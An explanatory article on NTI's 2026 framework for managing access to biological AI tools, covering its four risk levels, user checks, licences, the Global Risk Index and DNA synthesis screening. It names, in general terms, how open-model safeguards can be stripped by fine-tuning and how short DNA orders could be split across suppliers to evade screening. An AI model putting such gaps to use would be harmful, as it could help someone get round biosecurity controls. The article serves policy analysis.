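# NTI's managed access framework for biological AI tools

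## What is the proposal, and where did it come from?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a non-profit organisation in Washington that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Its biosecurity team, NTI | bio, spent years persuading companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order and who those customers are. Since 2023 it has applied similar thinking to artificial intelligence, which led it to propose managed access. Under this approach, how much access a user gets to a tool depends on the tool's risk and what its host knows about the user. Sarah Carter, a science policy consultant, and Greg Butchello, a programme officer at NTI | bio, set out the proposal in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). It would leave the least risky tools open to everyone and check users more strictly at each of three higher risk levels.

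### Biological AI tools and how developers release them

The framework defines a biological AI tool as an AI model trained on biological data to give predictions, insights or designs related to biology. The best known is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Other tools propose new proteins or predict how a virus will interact with its host. Many biological AI tools add little or nothing to the risk of misuse.

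When a biological AI tool poses a risk, the risk often comes from the same ability that makes the tool useful. Carter and Butchello give the example of vaccine development. A tool that estimates how deadly an emerging virus is, or how easily it spreads among people, can guide work on a vaccine. The same estimates could help a malicious user develop a more harmful variant.

How likely that is remains disputed. For *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 30 experts, who disagreed about how much risk AI added and which tools added most. They pointed to major barriers between designing a biological agent on a computer and making one that works, and noted that the tools took some expertise to use. The need for expertise now looks like less of an obstacle. Yassif, who headed NTI | bio when this work began, wrote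 in early 2026 that biological models were converging with large language models and AI agents, which would probably make them much easier for non-experts to use.

The risk also depends on how much of the model a developer shares. The code contains the architecture and the algorithms, which is enough for a reviewer to judge a new method, but it can't make predictions until someone trains the model. With the training data as well, a skilled user who can pay for the computing can build a model that performs equally well. For a very large model, the cost alone may be a sufficient barrier. Model weights are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with both the weights and the code has the finished tool and can run it, alter it, train it further on new data (fine-tuning) and pass it on without the developer's knowledge.

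A developer can instead keep the model on a host's computers and let people send it requests through an application programming interface (API). Users get the model's answers without receiving a copy of it, and the host can watch for odd patterns of use and refuse requests. Some APIs also let users fine-tune the model without releasing its weights. Google DeepMind uses both approaches for AlphaFold 3. Anyone can use a version of it online, and academic or other non-commercial users can download the weights.

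Carter and Butchello emphasize that an API can widen access as well as restrict it. A biologist who can't program and has no powerful computer may be unable to use a model's weights but still find the model very useful through a web page. However, someone has to pay for the computers that run it, and academic labs often have no money for a project once it is finished.

### Why other safeguards depend on access

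The case for managed access rests on a weakness in the alternatives. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the technical safeguards that developers might build into "biodesign tools", its name for these models, with protein design tools as its main example. One safeguard is software that compares requests or designs with known pathogens and toxins, then flags or refuses suspicious ones. Another is a cryptographically signed record of how a design was made, which a DNA company could read before filling an order. Developers might also train a model to avoid dangerous material, or leave that material out of the training data.

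A fully open release gives the user control over all of these safeguards. A user may be able to remove a screening step or a signed record by deleting a few lines of code. Restoring missing training data takes more work, but fine-tuning can do it. For example, the Arc Institute, Stanford University and Together AI developed the genome model Evo without training it on viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Within a month of Evo's announcement in February 2024, an outside team had described fine-tuning it on a virus that infects humans. Gene therapists use that virus as a delivery vehicle, so the project itself is not a concern, but it shows how little the omission restricted later users.

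A developer also cannot recall a model after making its code, data and weights public. Copies will probably stay in circulation even if the developer later discovers a danger. Guardrails are therefore dependable only while somebody controls access to the complete model. In the proposal, managed access both keeps some would-be misusers away from the tool and prevents users from removing its other safeguards.

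In 2024 Carter and colleagues called this a hypothesis. By the time of the framework, it had become a premise. Carter and Butchello describe managed access as "foundational" to monitoring and built-in guardrails, and NTI's *AIxBio*, the announcement of the launch event, uses similar language. Neither paper tests the claim by experiment. Both argue from how software works, and the argument is strong for ordinary open releases.

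The claim is weaker if it covers every possible safeguard. The 2024 paper describes two ways an open model might keep some protection. Cryptographic signatures could show whether a user had run the tool with its guardrails intact. Developers could also entangle the guardrail with the design function, so that removing the guardrail would break the design function for anyone who wasn't highly skilled. Both ideas needed more research and testing. Checks by DNA companies happen outside the model, so an open release does not remove them, although AI-designed sequences may make them harder to carry out.

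Many of the experts Carter and colleagues consulted doubted that leaving dangerous data out of training would prevent a model from revealing it. Designers build these models to handle cases they have not seen, so a model might infer the missing biology from related organisms, most accurately where pathogens resemble harmless ones. Cutting the data could also make the tool worse at legitimate work.

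The evidence for those doubts was suggestive at best. Evo performed well on many tasks beyond the kinds of data in its training set, but at the time of the paper researchers had not tested its predictions on the viruses its developers had excluded. The developers of OpenFold, an open-source version of AlphaFold 2, removed broad groups of protein shapes from the training data and found only a limited effect on how well the model handled them. That result concerns protein folding in general and does not settle whether a model could design a working pathogen. Carter and colleagues recommended a study of the question but warned that its findings might point people towards misuse. At least one interviewee wanted such work kept private or classified.

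NTI has been more receptive to controlling who receives data than to having developers leave data out of their own models. Yassif argues that withdrawing pathogen data already on the internet would probably fail and could harm public health work. She would instead manage access to the very large datasets that laboratories have yet to produce, because the next, more powerful models will need them. She leaves open whether such controls would have to cover only pathogens or much more of biology.

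### From the 2023 report to the 2026 framework

The proposal came a little over two years after an October 2023 report in which Carter and colleagues surveyed AI and biology broadly, including chatbots and automated laboratories. They recommended that developers adopt access controls for AI models generally, but listed access to biodesign tools as a subject for further research. They recognized that technical safeguards only succeed if developers control access, and that many biodesign tools were open source. They also recommended an international forum on AI and biology.

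The paper of November 2024 took up the research question. Carter and colleagues interviewed more than 20 specialists and discussed the preliminary findings with them and other experts at a workshop that summer (the paper gives June in one place and July in another). It ended with a set of pilot projects, four of them on managed access:

- a web platform where people could use protein design tools without taking full copies;
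- a study of who uses such tools, and why some prefer a download to an API;
- a written framework for managing access to the tools;
- a second written framework, for managing access to data, especially data not yet generated.

NTI's framework came out in January 2026. Some accounts date it to 2024, presumably because a paper published fourteen months before the framework recommended that somebody write one, with developers from universities and industry closely involved.

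Carter and Butchello prepared the framework in two phases. They first held six case-study interviews with developers and funders who had restricted access to a biological resource or considered it. These included an international vaccine collaboration and a US national laboratory whose epidemic model serves only federal agencies. Three of the six were still working out their arrangements, and a fourth, a foundation that shares datasets, limited access mainly so that contributors could publish first. The cases are therefore more useful as a record of practical difficulties, such as legal fees and the lack of a standard way to judge risk, than as evidence that restrictions prevent misuse.

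In the second phase, the authors interviewed 15 more people about an early version of the framework. They then circulated a full draft and took comments at a virtual workshop on 24 September 2025. More than 30 experts contributed. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that had also supported the 2024 paper, paid for the project. Claire Qureshi of Sentinel Bio is listed as a participant.

The published framework is guidance that its authors expect different groups of developers to adapt. When NTI released it, the organisation said it also planned to develop clearer risk tiers with other organisations and to explore building a platform to demonstrate the approach. The framework does not include the clearer tiers or the platform.

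### The AIxBio Global Forum

The forum that the 2023 report had recommended started sooner. NTI held the forum's first meeting online on 10 and 11 April 2024, with more than 25 biosecurity specialists, AI experts and policymakers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part, as did experts from China, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants also wanted to include countries without advanced AI of their own, since an outbreak would affect them too.

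The body is now called the AIxBio Global Forum, where "AIxBio" is short for the convergence of AI with the life sciences. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists its aims as a shared understanding of the risks, better tools and practices for reducing them, and the adoption of national and global governance. NTI names 19 of the Forum's more than 25 members, including people from Google DeepMind, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, Tianjin University and the Indian Institute of Science. The Forum publishes analyses, statements and recommendations. In its founding plan, *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals*, NTI expected the Forum to become an independent organisation with its own staff within two to three years, but NTI was still convening the Forum's work in the summer of 2026.

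Much of that work happens in technical groups. Two first met in autumn 2024, one on guardrails for biodesign tools and the other on forecasting and assessing risks. In summer 2026 NTI added a third with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and with technical input from SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes the third group's task as making tests of AI models' biological capabilities comparable across China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group covers biological AI tools as well as general-purpose models. Its findings may inform developers' decisions about who gets access, but it will not make those decisions for them. NTI does not publish the group's membership.

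The Forum's most prominent product so far is NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*, published in July 2025. It warns that AI could make biological attacks easier to carry out and more harmful, and could weaken defences such as DNA screening. Its signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. They ask governments, industry and others to develop "governance mechanisms, technical guardrails, and other approaches". The statement does not mention managed access, so signing it is not evidence of support for the framework. The accompanying announcement, *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*, adds NTI's own recommendations, which do not mention managed access by name either.

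NTI both runs the Forum and published the framework, and Butchello's job includes supporting the Forum. Carter signed the 2025 statement. Four of the 19 named Forum members (Andrew Hebbeler, Claire Qureshi, Ryan Ritterson and Nicole Wheeler) also contributed to the framework. At a meeting in Cambridge in June 2024, NTI presented the Forum's structure and the biodesign pilot projects to the same group of experts. That September, the Forum's group on biodesign tools discussed managed access, according to Teran, a consultant who wrote about the meeting for NTI. Two years later, NTI mentioned the framework in an account of the Forum groups' work.

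None of this is an agreement by the Forum's members. Carter and Butchello state that the report "was written by its named authors alone" and that its recommendations do not necessarily represent the views of everyone who took part. The copyright page carries the same disclaimer for NTI's board.

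## Which tools would be restricted, and how tightly?

The framework gives each biological AI tool a risk level from 1 (very low) to 4 (high). The level determines who may use the tool, but so does the kind of access they want. Some users want a copy of the full model, with its code, training data and weights, while others only need to send it requests through an API. Carter and Butchello set out the combinations in a table:

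| Risk level | Full model, with limits on further sharing | API, with oversight by the host |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | All users | All users |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | All users |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users who have a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users who need the tool for a specific project | Identifiable, legitimate users who have a reason to use the tool |

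To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs at least a working email address or phone number and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in these tools. The checks get stricter at the higher levels.

In the table, API access to a tool above level 1 requires the same checks as downloading a tool one level lower, so a level 3 tool behind an API is as easy to access as a downloadable level 2 tool. Only people who want to download a level 4 tool have to show a specific project.

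Even at level 4, some people outside the developer's team could obtain the weights. Carter and Butchello allow this because reviewers may need the full model to check a result, and other scientists may need it to reproduce or extend the work. They ask hosts to accept these as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible.

### What a host can do through an API

The easier terms for API access depend on whether the host can monitor what users do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), calls access control the most consequential safeguard because developers can't enforce the others without it.

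Several people Carter and Butchello interviewed thought even simple monitoring would help. A host could count each user's queries, look for odd patterns and ask heavy users for more proof of identity. It could also screen requests, for example by flagging a user of a general-purpose tool who asks for designs related to a high-risk pathogen. More ambitious hosts might use AI agents to look for patterns that simple rules would miss. After flagging a user or request, the host can log the event, contact the user or have the model refuse to answer. A few participants suggested a link to law enforcement for serious cases.

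A host that lets users fine-tune a model through the API can also monitor that process and keep its guardrails in place.

Carter and Butchello describe many of these approaches as underdeveloped and ask for investment in them, so that monitoring catches real risks without getting in the way of useful research. In *Know your scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) raise a more basic objection. They argue that keyword filters and output screening are badly suited to biology, because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do, and a new threat may not look like any known one. They would keep such screening but add checks on users and monitoring of what those users do.

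If they are right, an API is useful mainly because the host knows who is sending queries and what they usually ask for. This is a problem at level 2, where anyone can use the API without any checks. A host can't follow one user's pattern of queries without telling that user from the rest, and someone could divide the work among several anonymous accounts. A host could require registration anyway, but the table doesn't include that requirement.

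Carter and Butchello also give no measurement showing that oversight is worth one risk level. Oversight might be worth more for a tool with a narrow purpose, where unusual requests are easy to recognize, and less for a general one. The rule is easy to remember and apply, but it depends on a judgement about how much protection an API provides.

### Limits on passing a tool on

A user who downloads the full model can give it to someone else, so the framework adds licence terms to the checks. At level 1 an ordinary open-source licence may be enough, such as the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and redistribute software as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. At level 2 the licence should allow sharing only with other identifiable, legitimate users. At levels 3 and 4 it should forbid further sharing.

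Under the level 2 terms, any recipient who shares the model, for example with a colleague at another university, would have to make sure that the new user also qualifies. The original developer might never hear about it. The ban on sharing at levels 3 and 4 is simpler, since anyone else who wants the tool has to go to the developer or host.

A licence doesn't physically stop anyone from copying a file, and it is unlikely to deter a person planning a biological attack. Carter and Butchello suggest ways to strengthen the terms for riskier tools. Developers could require a signature instead of letting users click "I agree". They could also let approved users work with the weights on protected computers that prevent downloading or exporting, which would be much more secure than relying on users' promises. For tools with built-in guardrails, Carter and Butchello suggest licence clauses or technical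 measures to keep the guardrails in place.

Developers would have to write these licences largely from scratch, because no standard agreements exist for biological AI tools. Several of the organisations in the framework's case studies said templates would save them time and legal fees.

### How a developer would choose a level

A tool's risk depends on what it can do and how likely someone is to succeed in using it to cause harm. A good assessment therefore needs people who understand how weapons programmes work, where they tend to fail, what other resources an attacker could combine with the tool, and what different attackers can do. Carter and Butchello would like developers to work with such experts but accept that many have neither the contacts nor the money, so they offer those developers guidance as a substitute.

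A developer starts by asking whether the tool has misuse-relevant capabilities, meaning abilities that would help a person trying to cause biological harm. The framework lists possible misuse scenarios for eight categories of tool:

- viral vector design
- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
- pathogen property prediction
- host–pathogen interaction
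- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- experimental design, simulation and automation

The scenarios listed for each category broadly involve making a pathogen or toxin more harmful or more stable, helping it escape immunity or detection, or making it easier to produce. The developer has to judge how far each tool could help with one of its category's scenarios, since belonging to a category doesn't in itself make a tool dangerous.

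Three further factors can raise the level. One is training or validating a tool on new experimental data. A shortage of data limits these tools, especially for work on pathogens, so new data may give a model abilities that no other model has. The concern is greatest when a team produces new pathogen data on a large scale, or repeatedly tests a model's predictions in the laboratory and uses the results to improve it.

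Another factor is novelty. A model that produces working designs very different from anything in nature may deserve a higher level, particularly if experiments have confirmed that the designs work. The last factor is generality, the ability to make predictions or designs across a wide range of organisms or their parts.

Carter and Butchello encourage developers to consider whether and how tightly to restrict a tool before they train it. A team that expects to build a level 3 or 4 tool can then plan and budget for an API. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at levels 3 and 4 than at levels 1 and 2.

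### The Global Risk Index

The eight categories and their misuse scenarios come from the *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published in September 2025 by Toby Webster and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and the research institute RAND Europe. Webster also commented on NTI's framework, and his colleagues Cassidy Nelson and Sana Zakaria took part in the project.

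The Global Risk Index team found 1,131 tools from 76 countries by searching the literature, asking experts for suggestions and running some targeted searches, according to Zakaria's (2026) presentation, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. (Chan and colleagues give the total as 1,107.) The team narrowed the list to 367 tools that might have frontier capabilities, then selected 57 to cover a range of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities. They scored each of the 57 on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, and combined the results.

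RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern. Several of these could, for example, predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Another 15 were "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up. The team saw no need for immediate action on the remaining 29.

Many of the tools were already public. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites the Index's finding that 8 of the 13 high-concern tools (61.5%) were fully open source. It also cites a separate survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguard. Chan and colleagues note that 82.5% of all 57 tools in the Index had at least one open-source component.

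The 61.5% figure needs some care because availability was part of the score, so being open made a tool more likely to end up in the high-concern group. Chan and colleagues also report a more informative result from the Index, which found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was. In this sample, developers of the more worrying tools do not seem to have been more cautious about releasing them. This is the best evidence that something like NTI's tiers would change current practice. However, the sample is small and the team chose it to include the most advanced tools, so the finding that 23% were of high concern can't be assumed to apply to all biological AI tools.

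NTI's framework directs developers to the part of the Index on capabilities. Using the combined score to decide on access would be circular, because a developer's restrictions might lower a tool's score, and the lower score would then seem to justify releasing the tool.

Developers also can't use the Index to look up a level for their own tool. The Index has three grades and the framework has four, with no conversion between them. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the Index doesn't name the 57 tools either. They think this is a deliberate precaution, since a public list of the most dangerous tools would help people who want to misuse them. Developers therefore have to apply the criteria without seeing how the Index's team applied them to named tools. RAND is developing a calculator to help developers assess their own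 models, but does not intend it as a safety certificate.

### A gene-therapy model and a foundation model

Carter and Butchello give one example for each of the four levels. The level 1 example is a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules. The level 4 example is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on what different variants do.

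The level 3 example is a model trained on the genomes of an adeno-associated virus, which gene therapists commonly use to carry genes into a patient's cells. The model designs variants of the virus that can evade existing immunity, which is useful because a patient whose immune system recognizes the virus may not benefit from the treatment. The same ability would be alarming in a model of a dangerous virus, but Carter and Butchello note that this model is unlikely to work for other viruses.

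Suppose a gene-therapy laboratory wants to download the model and train it further on its own results. The developer would confirm the researchers' identity, check that they belong to the scientific community and ask why they need the tool. The licence would forbid them to pass the model on. If the laboratory only wanted candidate designs, it could use an API after a check of its contact details and affiliation. The host could watch for requests unrelated to gene therapy, which should be fairly easy to notice because the tool is so specialized.

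The level 2 example is a biological foundation model, a general model trained on large amounts of varied protein or genetic data. It works across many domains of life, but nobody has validated it experimentally. Anyone could use it through an API without checks, but a user who wanted the full model would face the same checks as a user of the gene-therapy model's API.

Generality is supposed to raise a tool's risk, yet the general model ranks a level below the one that works on a single virus. This is probably because the factors adjust a starting level set by the tool's capabilities. The gene-therapy model has a specific and worrying ability, and its narrowness helps keep it out of level 4. The foundation model has no demonstrated ability of that kind, so its generality raises it only from level 1 to level 2. This reading fits all four examples, but Carter and Butchello do not state it or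 explain how much weight each factor should have.

The weighting matters because a foundation model can have both generality and experimentally confirmed novel designs. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used one to generate a substantially modified virus, which infects bacteria and not people. The framework's guidance suggests that such a model should be above level 2, but doesn't indicate whether it belongs at level 3 or 4.

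Fine-tuning blurs the levels further. An outside team fine-tuned Evo, a general genome model, on a virus used in gene therapy, which is roughly the step from the level 2 example to the level 3 one. Under the framework, an approved user could download a level 2 model and do the same. The level 2 licence would still limit sharing to legitimate users, but the framework has no procedure for assigning a level to the new version.

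### Who decides when the level is unclear?

The scheme has no numerical thresholds. A model trained on new data "might warrant" a high level, and one that produces novel designs "might be considered" for a higher one. Two careful teams could therefore give the same tool different levels. If the tool is close to the boundary between levels 1 and 2, the choice of level would determine whether it becomes permanently available to everyone.

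Other schemes have the same problem. Chan and colleagues describe their own risk tiers for biological AI as a heuristic, not a validated scoring system. A capability can move between their tiers depending on context. Protein design, for example, is normally a moderate risk, but the risk rises if the user is an insider or can also order synthetic DNA, or if an AI system can carry out the experiments by itself. NTI's framework keeps a tool's level separate from what its host knows about the user. This makes the level easier to assign once and apply to everyone, but it won't reflect what a particular user could combine with the tool. Carter and Butchello do recognize one such case, noting that tools connected to laboratory robots may need additional oversight.

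Developers would assign the levels themselves, and they have reasons to choose a low one. Most scientific journals and many funders expect open release, so a higher level can make a paper harder to publish. Companies may have the opposite incentive, because restricting a tool can protect their commercial interests. The framework encourages developers to consult biosecurity experts, but it doesn't require outside review or name anyone who could settle a disagreement.

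Carter and Butchello reply that the scheme is a starting point for developers who don't have a full risk assessment. They expect people to refine the criteria with experience, and they ask funders to pay for public rubrics vetted by biosecurity experts. This is a reasonable answer to the lack of thresholds, since a rough grade is more useful to a developer than no guidance, and there is little evidence yet to support precise numbers. It is less convincing on who decides. Better criteria would reduce disagreements, but a developer could still choose the lower of two plausible levels.

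## How would users be checked, and who would do the checking?

Carter and Butchello list the checks in a second table. The checks accumulate, so a user who wants a riskier tool must pass those for the lower levels too. To download a full model, a user would need:

- at level 1, nothing;
- at level 2, a working email address or phone number, and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological AI tools;
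- at level 3, firmer proof of identity (a phone or video call, or government identification), evidence of belonging to the scientific community, and a training module on preventing misuse, if one is available;
- at level 4, evidence of a specific project, such as grant documents, proof that an institution supports or oversees the work, or confirmation from a colleague who knows the plans.

People who only want API access face the checks from one level down.

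Most of these checks are examples that a host can choose from. To judge whether someone belongs to the scientific community, for instance, a host could look at their publications, conference talks or employer's mission and, if those are inconclusive, accept a reasonable explanation. Level 3 in the table is for users "with a reason to access the tool", but none of the listed checks covers what that reason is, so a host would have to add that question.

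### Why buying DNA can take more paperwork

The checks follow a model that sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA have used for years. *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) describes current thinking among those sellers and recommends that they verify every customer's identity, using automated checks because there are so many orders. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American research organisation, wrote the paper after workshops with sellers, scientists and officials, and Carter sat on the planning committee.

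If an order contains a "sequence of concern", broadly one that matches a regulated pathogen or toxin, the seller should also establish that the customer has a legitimate and peaceful use for it. EBRC advises sellers not to ship such an order until they also have contact details for someone responsible for biosafety or biosecurity at the customer's institution.

The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023) describes what evidence sellers can accept. Some documents may be enough by themselves, such as a record that the institution reviewed and approved the project. Others work in combination, such as a publication history together with a research plan.

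Level 2 of NTI's scheme resembles the checks DNA sellers run on customers who order a harmless sequence. Levels 3 and 4 include some of the checks sellers use for sequences of concern, but are less demanding. Carter and Butchello note that sellers often want documents proving that the customer's institution is legitimate and a signed approval from its biosafety officer, but their table includes neither requirement, even at level 4.

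The difference presumably reflects what the user receives. Carter and Butchello leave level 1 tools unchecked partly because software doesn't supply the materials needed to make a design, and the same reasoning would support lighter checks at the higher levels. Someone with a dangerous design would still have to make it, often by ordering DNA and passing the seller's checks.

This argument depends on sellers making those checks, which were voluntary in the United States until recently. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) describes a US government policy issued on 5 November 2026 that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen their orders. The government will phase in the policy over 340 days.

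Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, welcomed the policy but noted that it covers only researchers with federal money. It also exempts sequences shorter than 50 base pairs, so someone could buy short pieces from several suppliers and join them together. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend screening beyond federally funded science. Until that happens, a privately funded user of a high-risk tool may still be able to find a seller that doesn't screen orders, which weakens the case for asking less of software users.

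### An applicant from a small institute

How many honest people the checks would exclude depends on how a host applies them. Suppose an applicant, Ama, has just joined a five-person research institute in Ghana. She works on gene therapy and wants to use the framework's level 3 example, a model that redesigns a virus used to carry genes into patients' cells.

She applies for API access first. The host needs her contact details and an affiliation, but her institute is too new to have its own email domain, so she uses a personal account. An automated system that looks for university addresses might reject her. A human reviewer could look up the institute's website or accept her membership of a scientific society, and would probably give her access.

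Later she wants the weights so she can combine the model with her own software. She can easily prove her identity with a passport and a video call, but her standing is harder to prove because her only two papers come from her doctorate at another university and her institute has published nothing. One host might accept the papers and an explanation of her move, but a stricter host could turn her down and still follow the guidance. The framework doesn't include an appeals process.

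If the tool were at level 4, the host might want a reference from a colleague who knows her plans. In an institute of five people, that colleague is likely to be a close collaborator, so the reference would add little.

Carter and Butchello acknowledge that measures of legitimacy often favour well-funded, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several of the people they consulted wanted flexible criteria for this reason. One wanted a human reviewer, rather than automated checks, to assess applications, and another stressed free or cheap access for all legitimate users. Carter and Butchello also propose easier access through APIs.

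An HHS guide gives a hypothetical example of flexible evidence. A hobbyist with no affiliation orders hundreds of short DNA fragments to her home, and the seller notices that some could be joined to make part of a plant virus. She explains that she is working on data storage and sends a research plan, several journal articles and a newspaper clipping about her part in a synthetic biology competition, and the seller fills the order. But the guide also lists a residential delivery address as a possible warning sign, so a seller who applied the list mechanically might have refused her.

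Flexibility also weakens security, because an honest applicant with a thin record may have to rely on a plausible explanation, which a dishonest applicant can easily supply too. It also makes it harder for platforms to apply their criteria consistently. Carter and Butchello want that consistency, but accept that decisions will ultimately rest on good-faith judgement. A host could ease this tension by publishing the alternative forms of evidence it accepts, so applicants like Ama know what to send.

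### Who would run the checks?

Developers could check users themselves. Many of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed thought a simple registration process for level 2 tools would reduce risk without burdening users much. Maintaining such a process for years is harder, especially where staff change often, and tools at levels 3 and 4 need people who can assess individual cases.

Those resources are unevenly spread across the six anonymous case studies. One small international organisation had built a tool that disguises dangerous sequences, to test whether DNA screening would still catch them. It expected to spend staff time on every applicant, and possibly to pay legal fees for data agreements and export rules.

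A small foundation that shares datasets has no formal procedure for checking users, but so far it has worked mostly with people it knows. It had already spent a lot of time and money on licensing because its contributors needed different terms, and it also pays ongoing hosting fees.

By contrast, a US national laboratory with a range of biodefence tools reported no difficulty with staff, computing, licences or checks on collaborators. It plans to share its AI design systems with vetted partners. Its most sensitive systems, which feed experimental results back into AI models, are available to outsiders only on site and under direct supervision.

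Such a laboratory seems well suited to checking users and hosting a shared platform, but some interviewees warned that foreign users and developers might find it difficult to join one run by the US government. Another worry was that some scientists would be reluctant to identify themselves, in case their research interests made them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

An international vaccine collaboration in the case studies expects users from all over the world and wants access to be fair and quick. But its models may combine pathogen data with human genomes or commercially protected material, and export controls could make some of the models difficult to share. It also worries about its legal liability as a funder.

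Existing research networks could do some of the checking. A funder or collaboration already knows its members and often their projects, so it can confirm much of what a level 3 or 4 check requires. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, has committed to a broad-access platform for its own biological AI tools. Carter and Butchello think networks are especially suitable for higher-risk tools. They would help Ama less, who would first have to get into one.

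For lower-risk tools, Carter and Butchello see more promise in a new, independent platform. It could host many similar models through APIs, let users compare them and show developers how people use their work. Interviewees thought this convenience would do most to attract users. They also expected the platform to be expensive because it would need computing, API development, software maintenance and user support.

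NTI has suggested that governments should pay for such platforms. Its slides for a workshop at the US National Academies, *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025), name the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health as agencies that should support them. In the framework, published nine months later, NTI asks funders in general for support.

Whoever runs the checks will also have to deal with journals. Several organisations in the case studies had negotiated with publishers to withhold certain data or tools. The laboratory whose epidemic model serves only federal agencies found few journals willing to publish results without the model. A platform could help by giving reviewers full access when they need it, and one participant suggested that journals create or support their own platforms.

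### What the framework recommends

Carter and Butchello address their recommendations to funders, developers and platforms:

- Funders should offer free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and pay for new platforms where necessary. They should also fund licence templates, better API monitoring and tools that help hosts verify users.
- Developers should consider biosecurity risks while building a tool, choose access controls that match its risk level, and share what they learn with other developers.
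- Platforms should use transparent criteria that they can defend, and offer secure, easy-to-use APIs with oversight. They should also make tools easy to find, test, adapt and maintain.

Once the approach is more common, Carter and Butchello want funders and governments to create incentives for wider adoption.

All of this is voluntary, and much of it depends on the funders, because developers without money or staff can't do their part unaided. The offer of computing is probably the most practical item, because hosting is one of the main costs of an API and a developer would get something useful in return for restricting a tool.

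### What identity checks can't establish

Even a well-funded host would have trouble checking users. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably large language models refuse dangerous biology questions. They favour giving verified scientists more access to sensitive information, but warn that people may share or fake credentials, that institutions vary in how well they oversee their researchers, and that intent is harder to verify than identity. Their paper is about language models, but the same problems would affect NTI's checks.

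DNA sellers already know that customers share logins. EBRC reports that senior researchers often open an account and give the login to everyone in the laboratory. Workshop participants considered separate accounts with an extra login step, but expected busy colleagues to approve each other's logins without checking. They concluded that sellers should verify the main account holder, who would then be responsible for knowing who ordered what.

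That compromise would work less well for an AI tool. A DNA order records a particular sequence and a delivery address. If six people share an API login, the host sees their queries mixed together and may miss one person's unusual behaviour.

Intent is harder to check, because a scientist with a genuine grant could still plan to cause harm. The project documents at level 4 make an implausible story easier to spot, but they can't rule out harmful intent. Identity checks are more useful against people with no scientific connections, who would have to invent an affiliation or persuade someone to help them. A few of Carter and Butchello's interviewees also thought that basic checks on API users could help keep out bots and large language models, although the framework requires no checks for level 2 APIs.

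### "Know Your Scientist"

In February 2026, Feldman and colleagues proposed having institutions answer for their researchers, to make identity checks more meaningful. The proposal borrows from the rules that require banks to identify customers and watch for money laundering. Its three tiers are layers of protection that operate together and are not based on a tool's risk.

In the first tier, a researcher applies through her university, company or other institution. The institution confirms her identity, role and purpose, then vouches for her to the model's host. The host decides which institutions it trusts, perhaps by looking for a biosafety committee or a good compliance record, and sets a higher standard for riskier models. It also refuses anyone who is on a government sanctions list or has a conviction under biological weapons laws.

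The second tier screens what the model produces. When a user generates sequences that resemble influenza proteins, for example, a reviewer can let her continue if she has said she is developing an influenza vaccine. The same sequences would lead to closer investigation if she has said she studies mitochondrial genomes. The third tier looks for suspicious patterns over time, and a person has to review the case before the host suspends anyone.

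Institutions and model hosts share responsibility because an institution knows its researchers but can't see how they use the model, while the host sees the queries but may know little about the person sending them. An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse tools could lose access for all its staff. Hosts could also share lists of excluded users so that a banned user can't move to another service.

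NTI's scheme has no comparable penalty for institutions. At level 4 a host may ask for evidence of institutional support, but the institution doesn't formally take responsibility for the user. Feldman and colleagues' proposal gives institutions a stronger incentive to vet users carefully, and its second and third tiers might catch some users whose behaviour doesn't match their stated purpose.

Their scheme would be harder on outsiders. Ama's institute might not have a biosafety committee or a record that hosts recognize, so she would need another institution to sponsor her and take responsibility for her work. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a refusal to sponsor someone is a sign of risk, but Ama might be refused only because she doesn't know anyone at a larger university. A mistaken entry on a shared exclusion list could also shut her out of many tools, and the proposal leaves appeals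 to whoever implements it.

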